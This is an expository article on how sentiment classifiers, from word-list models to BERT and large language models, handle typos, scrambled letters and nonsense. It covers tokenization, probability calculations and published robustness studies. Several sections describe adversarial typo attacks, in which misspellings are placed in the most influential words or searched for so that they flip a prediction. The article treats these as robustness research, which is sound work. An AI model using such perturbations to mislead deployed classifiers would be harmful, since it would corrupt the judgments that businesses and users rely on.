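# Typos, profanity and nonsense as tests of sentiment classifiers

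## What a sentiment classifier does with a piece of text

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of text positive or negative, or, in some systems, neutral. Companies use these programs on reviews, customer messages and social media posts when there are too many for staff to read. Film studios, for example, use them to gauge how audiences receive a release (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026, *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*). People often misspell words or swear in these texts, and occasionally they type nonsense. To test how classifiers handle such input, researchers alter or scramble a text in a controlled way and record what happens to the label.

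Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, define sentiment as "the positive or negative orientation that a writer expresses toward some object". This is distinct from the public's attitude to whatever the text mentions. Most people dislike war, but "The film follows a nurse through the last year of the war" expresses no feeling about anything, and "the best war film in years" is praise. Sentiment is also distinct from politeness, since "damn good" is praise too.

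### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier uses a list of words that somebody has scored in advance, with "great" at, say, plus two and "awful" at minus three. It adds up the scores of the words it finds and learns nothing from examples. Jurafsky and Martin note that hand-written rules of this sort are fragile because usage changes and words interact, as when "don't" changes the meaning of "love".

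A linear model over word counts multiplies the count of each word by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from data. In logistic regression, the standard version, training starts with all the weights at zero and goes through texts that people have labelled, adjusting the weights slightly after each one to move the prediction towards the label. "Awesome" ends up with a high positive weight and "abysmal" with a strongly negative one. Training doesn't check whether a word expresses emotion, so a word that merely appears more often in favourable reviews also gets a positive weight.

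Counting words also throws away their order. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, measured the effect of this with 21 positive sentences and their negations. A model that counted words and word pairs correctly switched to negative for 4 of the 21. A neural network that combined the words step by step along the grammatical structure of the sentence did so for 15. On ordinary film-review sentences, the two models were much closer, with 83.1 percent accuracy for the counting model and 85.4 percent for the neural network. Evidently, most of those sentences can be classified correctly by counting alone.

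The third kind of classifier is a neural network, which turns each word into a list of numbers and learns how to combine the lists. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the words in order and keeps a running summary. BERT and the closely related RoBERTa relate all the words of a text to one another. They first go through general training, in which they practise filling in hidden words in ordinary text. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) report in *The Text Classification Pipeline* that BERT's general training used 3.3 billion words. The networks are then adapted to sentiment through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled reviews.

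The fourth kind is the large language model (LLM), which has learned to continue text and to follow instructions. The user describes the task and asks for a label, usually without first training the model on sentiment. Gosai and colleagues report that accuracy on the standard film-review benchmarks rose from about 82 percent for early word-count models to 94–97 percent for BERT-type networks and 97–98 percent for LLMs.

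Those figures are for two labels. The task is much harder with five, from very negative to very positive. *Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) tested five current LLMs, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the five-label sentences from Socher and colleagues' collection, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 60 percent. The 2013 network, which was trained on that collection, scored 45.7 percent. Some of the remaining error probably arises because readers disagree about where "positive" becomes "very positive".

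Fine-tuned networks remain useful alongside LLMs. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) compared the two on Turkish text with three labels, and fine-tuned BERT models beat prompted LLMs. Results on the older kinds of classifier are therefore still relevant to systems that people might sensibly choose today.

Sentiment classifiers read text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. A model with a fixed word list replaces every word not on the list with the same placeholder, the unknown token (UNK). Most newer models instead break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces.

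### Why film reviews are narrow training material

Much of the training and test material comes from two collections of film reviews. Socher and colleagues built the first, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, from 11,855 sentences on Rotten Tomatoes. They split the sentences into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase, out of context, by moving a slider between very negative and very positive. The two-label version, SST-2, leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth, and keeps 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

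SST-2 became a standard test when Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a suite of nine language tasks. Their version has 67,000 training items. The treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences, so most of those items must be phrases taken from them. A classifier trained on this version is therefore trained on many phrases of only a few words, each labeled positive or negative.

The other collection, usually called IMDB after the website it came from, has 50,000 whole reviews, half for training and half for testing. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) explain in the notes to the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* that the labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. Four stars or fewer out of ten counts as negative and seven or more as positive. The collection has equal numbers of each and leaves out reviews with ratings in between. The training and test reviews cover different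 films, so a model gains little by memorising titles and actors' names.

Neither label exactly matches the definition. An SST label records how strangers read a fragment, and an IMDB label records the reviewer's verdict on the film, which a given paragraph of the review may barely mention. For most purposes the difference is small. A more important limitation is that both two-label datasets leave out texts without a clear feeling, so a model trained on them gets practice telling praise from complaint but almost none recognising text that contains neither.

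The treebank also covers only film reviews, and the sentiment of a word can depend on the subject. For example, "terrifying" can be praise in a review of a horror film, but it would be a complaint about a plane's landing. Much of the Rotten Tomatoes text is professional criticism, which has usually been edited, so the treebank probably contains few typos and little swearing for a classifier to learn from.

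The effect of moving a classifier to unfamiliar text is easier to see in emotion classification, a related task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that sort social media texts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. Each system is scored by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives every label equal weight. The best systems without task training scored about one point below networks fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test texts, but 8 to 15 points above networks fine-tuned on a different one. Moving a fine-tuned network to a new dataset therefore lowered its score by roughly ten points, even though the test texts were real messages. Misspelled or scrambled text can differ even more from a model's training data.

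### From a score to a probability

Inside the classifier, the evidence becomes a number before it becomes a label. Jurafsky and Martin work through a short film review with six hand-made features and made-up weights. Each feature's value times its weight gives its contribution to the score:

| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on a positive list | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
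| Words on a negative list | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Pronouns such as "I" and "you" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of the length (66 words and punctuation marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to a score z of 0.83. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so the model squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

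P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For z = 0.83, this gives P(positive) = 0.70. The review must be either positive or negative, so P(negative) is 0.30. The classifier outputs "positive", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it outputs, is 0.70.

The score z is called the log-odds. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio P(positive)/P(negative). At zero the two labels are equally likely, while a positive value favours "positive" and a negative value favours "negative". Researchers often prefer log-odds to confidence because confidence flattens out near its limits, which makes changes there easy to miss. Adding one to the log-odds raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.73 if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if they start at 4.

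Neural networks usually compute one score per label and convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one, but it also makes them depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 5 for positive and 4 for negative give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of −5 and −6. A text with a lot of evidence in both directions can therefore get the same probabilities as a text with hardly any evidence.

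A classifier with a third label, neutral, can assign an empty text to it, but only if the weights favor that label. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-label example, an exclamation mark adds 3.5 to the positive score and 3.1 to the negative score, and subtracts 5.3 from the neutral score. If the text has no other features, the classifier gives it a probability of 0.60 for positive, 0.40 for negative and almost zero for neutral.

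A confidence of 0.70 means a 70 percent chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain that when a calibrated model assigns 70 percent to a set of cases, about 70 percent of them should turn out positive. They add that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. The concept doesn't apply to gibberish, because gibberish has no true label.

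An LLM that answers "positive" gives a label but no measure of confidence. A researcher with access to the model's internal probabilities can get one by comparing those for the words "positive" and "negative". In September and October 2026, several companies also released "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Piccolo and colleagues point out that the makers of the closed systems do not document how they produce these numbers, which may simply be an LLM's probabilities for the label words.

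### Two demands on a good classifier

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on clean reviews leaves two other requirements untested. One is invariance, which means that the answer should stay the same when the text changes but the feeling does not. Typos are a way to test invariance. People read misspelled text with little effort, sometimes without noticing the errors, but language programs often lose accuracy on it, as *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) documents. The requirement applies only when readers can still recognize the original feeling. A typo that turns "not" into "now" may reverse the meaning for people too.

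One of the three positive words in Jurafsky and Martin's example review is "enjoyable". If the reviewer swaps the last two letters and types "enjoyabel", which isn't on any list, the score drops by 2.5 to −1.67, and P(positive) falls from 0.70 to 0.16. The classification changes from a mildly confident "positive" to a "negative" with a confidence of 0.84.

A classifier should also have low confidence when the text expresses no feeling, and nonsense tests this. A two-label classifier has to choose a label, so the best it can do is give a probability near 0.50. If the text is ten random words, none of them on either list and none of them a pronoun or "no", the example model has only the length term and the constant to add up. The score is 0.7 × 2.30 + 0.1 = 1.71, which makes P(positive) 0.85. With a hundred such words, it rises to 0.97. These weights were invented for a textbook, and a trained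 model would have different ones, but in any such model, a feature that has weight but is unrelated to feeling still affects the score when no other features are present.

A classifier can handle typos well and still fail on nonsense, or the reverse. A program that answered "positive" with 0.99 confidence to everything would never change its answer because of a typo, but it would be just as confident about gibberish. A plain word list has nearly the opposite problem. It correctly gives gibberish a total score of zero, but it also gives no score to "wonderful" when the word is misspelled.

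## How a misspelled word reaches the model

A classifier has to turn text into tokens before it can process it, and this is the step that typos disrupt. For example, a reviewer might type "beuatiful" instead of "beautiful", swapping the third and fourth letters.

A word-level model has "beautiful" on its fixed list but almost certainly lacks "beuatiful", so it replaces the misspelling with UNK. It would do the same with "dreadfull" or an unfamiliar surname, which makes the three indistinguishable in the input. A subword model rarely needs UNK, because its list includes short pieces and single letters. It splits "beuatiful" into fragments, such as "be", "ua" and "tiful" (an invented split, since every tokenizer has its own list). A character or byte model reads nine symbols for either spelling, and the two sequences differ only in the third and fourth.

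### What one lost word does to the score

The weights in this example are invented. A word-level linear model reads "a dull plot but beautiful photography". It gives "dull" a weight of −1.6 and "beautiful" +2.1, while the other words, the constant and UNK all have a weight of zero. The log-odds are therefore +0.5. A typo in one word removes that word's weight from the sum:

| Misspelled word | Log-odds | P(positive) | Label |
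|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | 0.62 | Positive |
| "beautiful" | −1.6 | 0.17 | Negative |
| "dull" | +2.1 | 0.89 | Positive |
| "photography" | +0.5 | 0.62 | Positive |

The effect of a typo depends as much on the rest of the sentence as on the misspelled word. If the whole review is "beautiful photography", the typo lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.50, which favors neither label. If it is "a gripping plot and beautiful photography", with "gripping" at +1.9, the probability only falls from 0.98 to 0.87 and the label stays positive. A typo is most likely to change the label when it hits a heavily weighted word and the remaining words have weights of the opposite sign. In a trained model, UNK may also have its own weight, learned from the rare words it replaced during training, so a typo can add a little spurious evidence as well as remove real evidence.

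Neural networks also depend on some words far more than others, though they don't add up fixed weights. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) ranked the words of SST sentences by gradient, a measure of how strongly a small change in the numbers representing a word affects the model's error. The study then tried several keyboard typos in one word and counted a failure if any of them changed the prediction. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9 percent on clean text to 69.0 percent when the typos were in the word with the largest gradient, 86.1 percent for a random word, and 91.7 percent for the word with the smallest gradient. Because the search tried several typos per word, even the drop for a random word overstates the harm from a single ordinary typo.

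### Fragments in place of words

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, handles a word that isn't on its list by taking the longest listed piece that matches the beginning. It then does the same with what remains until it reaches the end of the word. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, and Sun and colleagues print some of the results. The sign ## marks a piece that continues a word:

| Intended word | Typed | WordPiece tokens |
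|---|---|---|
| nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |
| rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| driving | drivibg | dr, ##ib, ##g |
| inspire | inspird | ins, ##pi, ##rd |
| robustness | robustnesss | robust, ##ness, ##s |
| and | abd | abd |

Splitting is harmless in itself. WordPiece also splits the correctly spelled "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", which preserve its meaning. The extra letter at the end of "robustnesss" leaves "robust" intact. But the first piece of "rathee" is "rat", which has associations from its use in ordinary text. Such a fragment can mislead the model, whereas UNK would only be uninformative. This may partly explain why word-level models lost less accuracy than BERT to the typos that Sun and colleagues chose. The typo "abd" is on WordPiece's list, so BERT treats it as a separate word.

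Changing one letter can alter more of the model's input than deleting a whole word. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested five kinds of tokenizer and counted the tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the altered one. Substituting a single character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such errors than those that already split words into small pieces. Multilingual BERT, for example, has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro".

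The number of changed tokens is an imperfect guide to the damage. When Tao and colleagues compared word edits with character edits that changed equally many tokens, the word edits shifted the model's internal representation of the text about three times as far. The fragments of a misspelled word evidently preserve some of its content.

### BERT under rising noise

Kumar and colleagues were building a system to screen job applicants over WhatsApp, and the applicants made many typing errors on their phones. To measure the effect on BERT, they replaced a random share of the characters in each text with neighbouring keys on the keyboard, so a "d" might become an "s" or an "f". They fine-tuned and tested BERT at ten noise levels on IMDB and SST-2. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive texts that it finds.

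The noise level is a percentage of characters, and the corresponding percentage of words is much higher. The second column below is a calculation for five-letter words, on the assumption that errors strike each letter independently:

| Characters replaced | Five-letter words with an error | F1 on IMDB | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
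| 7.5% | 32% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 49% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 17.5% | 62% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 22.5% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Most of these misspelling rates are far higher than in normal writing. Few people misspell even a quarter of their five-letter words. The early rows are the relevant ones for real reviews, and even there the loss on IMDB is considerable.

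The larger effect on IMDB is odd, because a long review usually contains many opinion words. By the arithmetic of the invented example, typos should affect it less than they affect a single sentence. The explanation may be that BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so when words break into fragments, less of a long review fits. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

Kumar and colleagues added the noise before dividing the data into training and test sets, so BERT was trained on the same kind of typos and still did badly. They attribute the poor performance to WordPiece. In their view, no combination of the vectors for "nat", "##ue" and "##e" comes close to the vector for "nature", and a few such substitutions can change the meaning of a sentence.

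The researchers also tried two other tokenizers, but only on a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are. One split the text at spaces, which turned every misspelled word into UNK. The other cut words into runs of up to six characters. Neither helped. With 10 percent of characters replaced, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.65 with WordPiece, from 0.69 to 0.41 with splitting at spaces, and from 0.73 to 0.46 with character runs. However, BERT had been pretrained with WordPiece, and the alternatives were already much worse on clean text. The comparison therefore can't separate the harm done by splitting from the harm done by the missing letters, and the case against WordPiece rests mainly on the examples.

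### Unfamiliar spellings or lost letters

A cleaner test is to scramble words in a way that the model can learn. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) alphabetized the inner letters of every word of four or more letters in English Wikipedia, so "people" became "pelope". Under this rule, "beautiful" and the typo "beuatiful" both become "baefituul". They built a new tokenizer from the sorted text, trained a small BERT on that text from scratch, and then fine-tuned the model on standard tasks, including SST-2.

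After equal training, the model for sorted text scored 0.785 on SST-2 and a model for normal text scored 0.847. With three times as much training, the model for sorted text reached 0.846, but the model for normal text didn't get the extra training and might have improved too. A third model, for text with the first and last letters sorted too, scored 0.858 without extra training.

Sorting a word's letters makes some words identical, such as "form" and "from", but this is rare. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct word forms have the same sorted spelling as another. When Sperduti and Moreo hid such words and used an ordinary BERT to choose between the candidates from context, it picked the right one about 97 percent of the time.

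For sentiment, then, the order of the letters hardly matters once a model has learned the new spellings. "Pelope" is a single token in the new tokenizer, and it appears wherever "people" would have. Random typos are harder because they turn one word into dozens of different strings, each too rare to learn. This would explain why training on noisy text didn't keep BERT's performance from dropping in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, although their typos also replaced letters, which destroyed some information.

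### How large language models rebuild broken words

LLMs also mostly use subword tokens, yet they often respond to misspelled text as if it were spelled correctly. Several studies since 2024 have examined the models' internal workings to find out why. These studies test whether a model recovers a word, matches it to a definition or answers a question, but none measures sentiment.

An LLM passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's state on its own. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama2-7B stores as single tokens and swapped, deleted or inserted a letter. After each layer, they checked whether the state of the misspelled word's last token was closer to the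 vector of the intended word than to any other in the model's vocabulary. This was true of about 40 percent of the misspelled words at the best layer, near the middle of the network, and of 66 percent at one or more layers. When they cut correctly spelled words into pieces, the figures were above 80 percent and 93 percent.

The model thus failed to recover a third of the misspelled words. But the test is stricter than sentiment classification requires. If the fragments of "beuatiful" produced a state closest to "lovely", Kaplan and colleagues would count that as a failure, even though a classifier could still get the label right.

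They describe the repair as a two-step process. In the first few layers, attention gathers information from the earlier fragments into the last one, and the feed-forward networks then retrieve the complete word from an "inner lexicon". To test the second step, they cut country names into two pieces and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88 percent correctly. Accuracy fell to 41 percent when they cancelled the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, and to 74 percent when they cancelled the same number of updates at random.

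Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found the same division of labour in twelve models but dispute the idea of a lexicon. When they gradually increased the output of the crucial feed-forward layer in Llama2-7B, the representation of the word improved smoothly, whereas looking up a stored entry should have produced a jump. They also show that how well the model recovers a word depends on where the word is split. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same next words as after "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". They used only correctly spelled words, but a typo also changes where a word is split, so two equally small typos in "beautiful" could well differ in how much of the word the model recovers.

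*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rebuilt word is useful to the model. The researchers fed three LLMs questions one character at a time and deleted the component of the hidden states that corresponded to the recovered words. Accuracy dropped sharply when the deletion started from the early layers, but changed little when it started from late layers. The amount of recovery doesn't explain why some models cope better than others, though. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51 to 55 percent of the words and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy compared with normal tokens, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56 to 71 percent and lost more than 30 points.

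There is less evidence for parts of the network that specialise in typos. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They inserted a stray character, as in "youneg", and looked for neurons that were more active than with the clean text or with a correctly spelled word split into as many pieces. Switching off the top 0.5 percent of these "typo neurons" in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy from 86 to 73 percent on misspelled definitions and from 100 to 84 percent on clean ones. These neurons evidently contribute to reading in general, and the method doesn't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts. The evidence for special attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, is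 weaker still. In the two larger Gemma 2 models, removing random heads did more harm than removing the "typo heads".

For sentiment, the available results cover only the models' outputs, not their internal processing. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean SST-2 text and then replaced characters with random ones. Accuracy fell from 91 percent to 83 percent with a tenth of the characters replaced, 71 percent with a fifth and 55 percent with three tenths. BERT's F1 in the 2020 experiment was 0.70 at a tenth and 0.54 at a fifth. The two studies use different kinds of noise and different scores, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that LLMs repair moderate damage and fail when too little text is left.

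### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that reads characters or bytes avoids the sudden change of tokens, because a typo leaves most of its input the same. It still has to learn which strings form which words, and "beuatiful" seldom or never appears in its training data.

Tao and colleagues isolated this advantage by giving CANINE, a character-level model, and three subword models the same additional training. With a tenth of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70 percent of its clean score on a sentence-similarity task, while the subword models kept 49 to 55 percent. When words were missing instead, all four did about equally well, which suggests that the difference came from the tokens. *ByT5* (2021) reports that its byte-level model lost less performance than the subword model mT5 under every kind of noise tested. Changes of upper and lower case did ByT5 little harm, but capitals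 with a space after each letter harmed it a great deal. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) compared a byte-level LLM with Llama 3 and found that the byte-level model was better at manipulating characters, scoring 99.9 percent on two spelling tasks. None of these comparisons tests sentiment, and a model that can spell a word may still fail to recognise the feeling in a misspelled one.

The advantage is also smaller for some misspellings than for others. *BiPhone* (2023) imitates the misspellings people make when the sounds of their first language influence how they spell English. Both mT5 and ByT5 lost accuracy on language tasks with these misspellings, and ByT5 was only slightly more robust. Running a spelling corrector first helped mT5 a little but made ByT5 worse on every task, because the corrector sometimes put in the wrong word, which lowered ByT5's accuracy more than the misspelling had.

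## How often ordinary typos change the prediction

The way a model splits a misspelled word explains how a typo can mislead it, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers run a classifier on a text, make a small random typo, run the classifier again and compare the two answers. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of texts and count the answers that changed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this an invariance test. Its result is a failure rate:

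failure rate = texts whose predicted label changes / texts tested

The formula uses only the classifier's predictions before and after the typo. A company can therefore run the test on today's customer messages without having someone read and label them first, which measuring accuracy would require. But the test detects only inconsistency, so a classifier still passes if it mistakes a complaint for praise both times.

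### Changed answers and lost accuracy

A failure rate is easy to confuse with a drop in accuracy. Suppose a two-label classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right. Typos then turn six of its right answers wrong and four of its wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only two points, from 90 to 88 percent, although ten answers changed. With two labels, the relationship is:

failure rate = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right)

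drop in accuracy = (right to wrong) − (wrong to right)

The failure rate is therefore never smaller than the drop in accuracy on the same texts, and it can be much larger. With three or more labels, an answer can also change from one wrong label to another, which raises the failure rate but leaves accuracy unchanged. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, measured both on health questions and on tweets about vaccines, though they inserted false health claims instead of typos. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano each changed about 19.5 percent of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8.

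Some changed answers are improvements. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 200 short reviews after fine-tuning on SST-2. Typos changed about three of the predictions, or 1.5 percent. One of these reviews describes a satire whose ambitions "far exceed the abilities" of somebody involved. The model switched from positive to negative, which looks like the better label, when "exceed" became "exced". The only other typo failure printed in the paper, about a "disjointed, haphazard script", also seems to correct a wrong answer, but an invariance test counts both changes as errors.

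The test also assumes that the typo leaves the meaning intact, which seems safe for most small edits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) showed 20 people texts with one to three small changes, mostly misspellings. On average, the participants judged 94 percent of the texts to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. However, they could also see the original texts, which makes a garbled word easier to read.

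An edit that alters the meaning of a text is more likely to change the prediction, so false alarms are more common among failures than among all edits. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked 937 failures by hand and judged only about 60 percent to be genuine faults. Their edits included paraphrases and word substitutions as well as typos, so the share for typos alone may differ.

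### CheckList: five systems and a set of airline tweets

The best-known invariance tests of sentiment classifiers come from CheckList, a method and software package that Ribeiro and colleagues built to test language programs one ability at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services, Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The vendors listed social media as a use for their services, so the invariance tests used unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. The results are from November 2019, and a second run in April 2020 gave similar results.

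Two details affect how to read the numbers. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only two labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues treated a probability of positive between one third and two thirds as "neutral". They also counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The share of tweets whose label changed at all may therefore be somewhat higher than these failure rates, in percent:

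| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Exchange neutral words, such as "the" for "our" | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add random web addresses and handles | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

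A single swap changed the prediction for about one tweet in ten at worst and one in 26 at best. Many swaps occur in words that have little to do with sentiment. In one printed example, "@JetBlue" becomes "@JeBtlue", and the airline's name should have no bearing on whether the customer is pleased.

Typos are mild compared with the other changes in the table. In all five systems, replacing a place name changed more answers than swapping two letters did. Spelling can't explain those failures, since "Canada" in place of "Cuba" is spelled correctly, and it expresses no feeling either. Some tweets are probably so close to the border between two labels that almost any edit will change the prediction, and part of the failure rate for typos must come from the same tweets. The comparison is rough, since a new place name or a web address alters more of the text than two swapped letters do.

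Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." These had a known right answer, so they tested correctness rather than invariance. Microsoft's service made no mistakes, Amazon's failed on 4.8 percent and Google's on 7.6 percent. BERT failed on 94.6 percent and RoBERTa on 81.8 percent, because their training reviews were all positive or negative.

A model that assigns an extreme probability to nearly every text places few texts near the boundary between labels, so a typo rarely changes the label. Some of BERT and RoBERTa's stability under typos may therefore come from overconfidence. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this, but it would help to explain why these two research models, trained on film reviews, were steadier on airline tweets than most of the commercial services.

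Sentiment was less sensitive to typos than the other tasks in the study. When the models had to decide whether two questions from Quora were duplicates, one swap changed 18.2 percent of BERT's answers and 12.0 percent of RoBERTa's. In a reading test, where a larger BERT had to find the answer to a question in a passage, a swap in the question changed 11.6 percent of its answers. A review or tweet often expresses the same feeling in several words, whereas a question may depend on one.

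The figures for commercial services are dated. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's service. The team wrote roughly 30 tests of its own, found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

### The words and slips that do most damage

CheckList placed its typos at random and reported an average. Sun and colleagues, whose Adv-BERT study found that a typo harms BERT most in the word with the largest gradient, also tested what happens as typos accumulate. These are BERT's accuracies on SST, in percent, starting from 92.9 on clean text:

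| Typos allowed per sentence | Words with the largest gradient | Random words | Words with the smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

Ten typos in unimportant words did less harm than one typo in the most important word. In the middle column, accuracy falls to 39.3 percent, whereas it would level off near 50 percent, the result of guessing between two labels, if typos only destroyed information. It falls further because the program chose words at random but still searched for a damaging typo within each one. The figures therefore lie between accuracy under ordinary typos and worst-case accuracy, the share of texts that a model still classifies correctly under every permitted change.

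Sun and colleagues also compared types of typo and found that hitting a neighbouring key did the most damage and inserting an extra letter the least. Their explanation is that an extra letter often leaves BERT's word pieces nearly intact, while a wrong key produces rare strings such as "9wn" for "own".

Human readers notice different typos from the ones that harm BERT's predictions. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot any typo in a set of 100 sentences. When each sentence had five typos in the words that affected BERT's prediction most, the readers noticed something wrong in about 19 sentences on average. They noticed something wrong in about 41 when the five typos were in the words that affected it least. "Ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks wrong at once, probably because "it's" is so familiar, but the typo didn't change BERT's prediction.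 If writers proofread the way these people read, the typos they miss will tend to be the ones that harm BERT's predictions.

### A much higher estimate for BERT

Moradi and Samwald found a much larger effect with random edits. They changed one character in a randomly chosen word of each SST sentence, without looking for a damaging edit. The accuracy of a large BERT model fell from 92.2 percent to between 75.5 and 78.3 percent, depending on whether they inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated a character. Swapping two neighbouring characters lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, so at least 13.9 percent of the predictions must have changed, compared with 5.2 percent in CheckList.

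The two studies used different texts and different versions of BERT, and CheckList ignored small shifts in probability, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues picked a word at random and then chose a typo within it for its effect, which left accuracy at 86.1 percent. Moradi and Samwald's edits did more harm, even though they were random.

In Moradi and Samwald's results, one edit lowered BERT's score by an average of 17.4 points across all the character-level changes, but allowing up to four edits increased the drop only to 21.3. If the effects of typos added up, the second, third and fourth should have lowered the score by much more than another 3.9 points. Moradi and Samwald also describe the five-label version of SST, but 92 percent would be an extraordinary score on it, so they probably used two labels. They don't explain the size of the drop,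 and until somebody reproduces it, the lower estimates from the other two studies are more credible.

In the study, ELMo, an older network that builds each word's representation from its characters, lost 11.2 points on misspelled text, while BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet lost 17 to 18. But ELMo started from a lower score, and all four models scored about the same on the misspelled text.

### ChatGPT in 2023

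In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to label Amazon product reviews and SST sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They then misspelled one word per text by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter. Accuracy fell from 0.894 to 0.764 on the Amazon reviews and from 0.807 to 0.613 on SST. Such large losses from one typo would suggest that ChatGPT coped no better than BERT.

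It isn't clear, however, that the typos were ordinary ones. Ouyang and colleagues took the four operations from TextAttack, a software package for building attacks on language models, and they call the results "adversarial texts" with an "attack success rate". For two other kinds of change, they ranked the words of each text by importance to its sentiment and altered the most important first. For typos, they don't explain how they picked the word or whether they tried several misspellings and kept one that worked. If they did, the results are for deliberately chosen typos and are weak evidence of how often a random slip changes ChatGPT's answer.

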